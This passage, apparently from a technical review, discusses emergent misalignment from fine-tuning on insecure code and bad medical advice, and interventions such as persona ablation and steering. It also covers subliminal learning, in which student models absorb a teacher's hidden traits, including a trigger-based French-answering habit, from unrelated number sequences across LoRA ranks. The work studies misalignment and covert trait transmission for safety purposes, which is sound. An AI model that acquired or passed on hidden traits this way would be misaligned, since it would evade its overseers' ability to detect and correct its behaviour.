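Interventions test the hypothesis more directly, because they can remove the persona while leaving the rank unchanged. Helena Casademunt and colleagues (2025) developed concept-ablation fine-tuning, which removes chosen directions from the model's activations throughout training but not afterwards. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the method reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B.

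Drake and Eberstadt applied the same method to their single persona direction, using rank-32 LoRA. Across three seeds, average misalignment fell from 5.1% to 1.2%. Removing a random direction instead left it at 5.0%.

This success counts against the capacity hypothesis. If a rank-32 update were too small to learn insecure coding without the persona, blocking the persona should have badly damaged the narrow skill. Yet the rate of insecure code was 8.0%, compared with 10.4% with a random direction removed instead. The adapter evidently had enough capacity to learn most of the skill another way. Training may have used the persona because it was easier to find, as Soligo and colleagues argue, rather than because nothing else would fit. Repeating the experiment at rank one would be a better test, since a rank-one adapter should have the least capacity.

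Rewording the training prompts worked even better at the same rank. Drake and Eberstadt added a statement that presented the flawed code as a legitimate security exercise, similar to Betley and colleagues' security-course control. In each of three seeds, none of the model's 800 answers was misaligned. The statement also weakened the narrow skill, reducing insecure code from about 28% to 10% on a separate coding test.

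Steering had the opposite effect on medical advice. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the persona direction from the activations during full fine-tuning, but not during testing. The table gives averages over three seeds.

| Model | No steering | Steering away from the persona | Steering along a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5–19.4% (range) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

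They suggest that removing the direction helps when the persona is a shortcut to a distant task, such as insecure code, but backfires when it belongs to a more distributed solution, as with bad advice. A simpler explanation is that training responds differently to steering and ablation. If the task needs a shift of 1 along the persona direction and steering subtracts 4, training must produce a shift of 5, all of which remains when the steering stops. Ablation removes whatever the model writes along the direction, so writing more doesn't reduce the loss.

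The two experiments also used different data and different fine-tuning methods, so they don't show which difference reversed the result. Ablating the persona during full fine-tuning on medical advice would help settle this.

The same arithmetic explains why Drake and Eberstadt found no extra misalignment when they steered the model towards the persona while fully fine-tuning it on insecure code. The model gave 12 misaligned answers out of 2,400 both with and without steering. If steering already supplies the persona, training does not push the model to learn it.

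The steering results support one part of the hypothesis. Only the persona direction increased misalignment, so training on bad medical advice seems to restore the persona because doing so lowers the loss. But this happened under full fine-tuning, so it does not depend on low rank.

### Subliminal learning and rank

Rank appeared to matter even more in subliminal learning, where a model acquires a trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. They told one model, the teacher, to love a particular animal and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model, the student, on the numbers, and it tended to name the same animal as its favourite.

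*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at different LoRA ranks. The table shows how often students of a teacher model that favoured wolves named a wolf. The default system prompt tells the model it is Qwen, and the other replaces that name with "Claude". The original model named a wolf 8.9% of the time.

| LoRA rank | Default prompt | Prompt with "Claude" |
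|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 38.9% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 46.0% |
| 4 | 9.1% | 51.5% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 65.6% |
| 16 | 22.0% | 75.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 74.4% |
| 64 | 46.3% | 67.2% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 56.5% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 42.1% |
| 512 | 10.3% | 14.4% |

The preference peaked at rank 32 with the default prompt and at rank 8 for cats. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning, and Nief and colleagues concluded that LoRA causes it.

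Rank looks less decisive in the second column, where changing one name in the prompt raised the rate at rank 1 from 1.2% to 38.9%. The effect also depended on text shared between training and testing. Nief and colleagues found that switching the adapter on only at the "Qwen" tokens of the default prompt recovered most of the effect. The update responded to something present in every prompt, as the smallest update does in the example with ten security flaws.

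### A theorem without a rank limit

Cloud and colleagues had already given a theoretical reason to doubt that subliminal learning needs LoRA. They proved that, under certain conditions, training a student to imitate a teacher on any data moves the student towards the teacher.

Suppose the teacher and the student start with the same weights, and the teacher takes a small training step Δ_T. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights, the teacher's outputs change by about JΔ_T. A student that trains to match them, with squared error and learning rate η, takes the step

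Δ_S = η × average of JᵀJΔ_T

The overlap between the two steps is therefore

Δ_S · Δ_T = η × average of ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

The student never moves away from the teacher, whatever inputs it trains on. If the teacher took a gradient step that strengthened a trait, then to a first approximation the student's step cannot weaken that trait.

The argument assumes that every weight can change. With LoRA, the first step passes through the random matrix A, so the inequality holds on average over random choices of A but not for every choice. The theorem therefore fits full fine-tuning better than LoRA. It covers only small steps and does not show that the effect is large. It also concerns a teacher that acquired its trait through training, whereas the animal-loving teachers were given theirs in a prompt.

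A small-network experiment by Cloud and colleagues shows that narrow training can generalise broadly without a rank limit. The teacher network learns to classify handwritten digits using ten of its outputs, and has three extra outputs that are not trained. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher trains only to match the extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it learns to recognise digits.

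*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeated this experiment with LoRA. Given enough noise images, the student's accuracy rose with rank until about rank 16, then levelled off. Recognising ten digits seems to require at least about ten directions, and an adapter of lower rank cannot copy them all. When the researchers restricted the teacher's update to rank one, low-rank students did best and fully fine-tuned students did worst. The best rank therefore depends on how complex the transmitted trait is.

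### Low rank as one constraint among several

Feng and colleagues also explained the peak that Nief and colleagues had found in language models. The earlier study had used the same learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need a higher rate. When Feng and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each rank, the peak disappeared, and the student's preference fell steadily as rank increased from 1 to 256. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named a cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

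The amount of data matters as much as low rank, although tuning makes low rank look more important. Feng and colleagues found that with 500,000 sequences, the preference was strong at every rank they tested and under full fine-tuning. Repeating a small dataset did not have the same effect. They suggest that a large update can memorise a few thousand sequences, but that as the number grows, the simplest way to fit them is to adopt the preference that produced them. The broad trait then explains the data well, much as a malicious author would explain insecure code.

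*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found a similarly weak dependence on rank in students trained on 100,000 sequences. Training made the answer with the teacher's trait about 48 times as likely at rank 8 and 31 times as likely at rank 256. Fully fine-tuned students of a teacher with a preference for cats also generated cats more often than the original model.

How much of this a developer would see depends on how they choose the learning rate. Feng and colleagues reported results for each rank at the learning rate that transmitted the most preference. When they instead chose the rate with the lowest loss on held-out number sequences, preferences for cats and dolphins still transferred less as rank increased, but preferences for owls and dogs barely transferred at any rank.

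The effect of rank also depends on the trait. Feng and colleagues trained student models from a teacher model with a hidden habit of answering in French when a question contained a woman's name. This habit transferred best at ranks 3 to 8, rather than at rank 1. The ability to count letters transferred about equally well at every rank from 1 to 128. Full fine-tuning transferred both traits least.

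Other constraints can replace low rank. A rank-128 student trained on 10,000 sequences acquired no preference for cats. When Feng and colleagues added an L² penalty, which shrinks the adapter's weights during training, the student named a cat 78% of the time, compared with 62% for an ordinary rank-8 student. The L² penalty made the update behave almost like a rank-one update. With an L¹ penalty, which sets many weights to zero, the student named a cat 80% of the time, but the update remained spread over about 21 directions.

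This helps explain how LoRA could favour broad changes without disturbing more features. In the example with ten security flaws, an update that wrote to the persona direction needed about an eighth of the norm of one that wrote a single kind of flaw to reduce training error by the same amount. Anything that favours small or simple updates will tend to favour such a change, whether or not it limits the rank.
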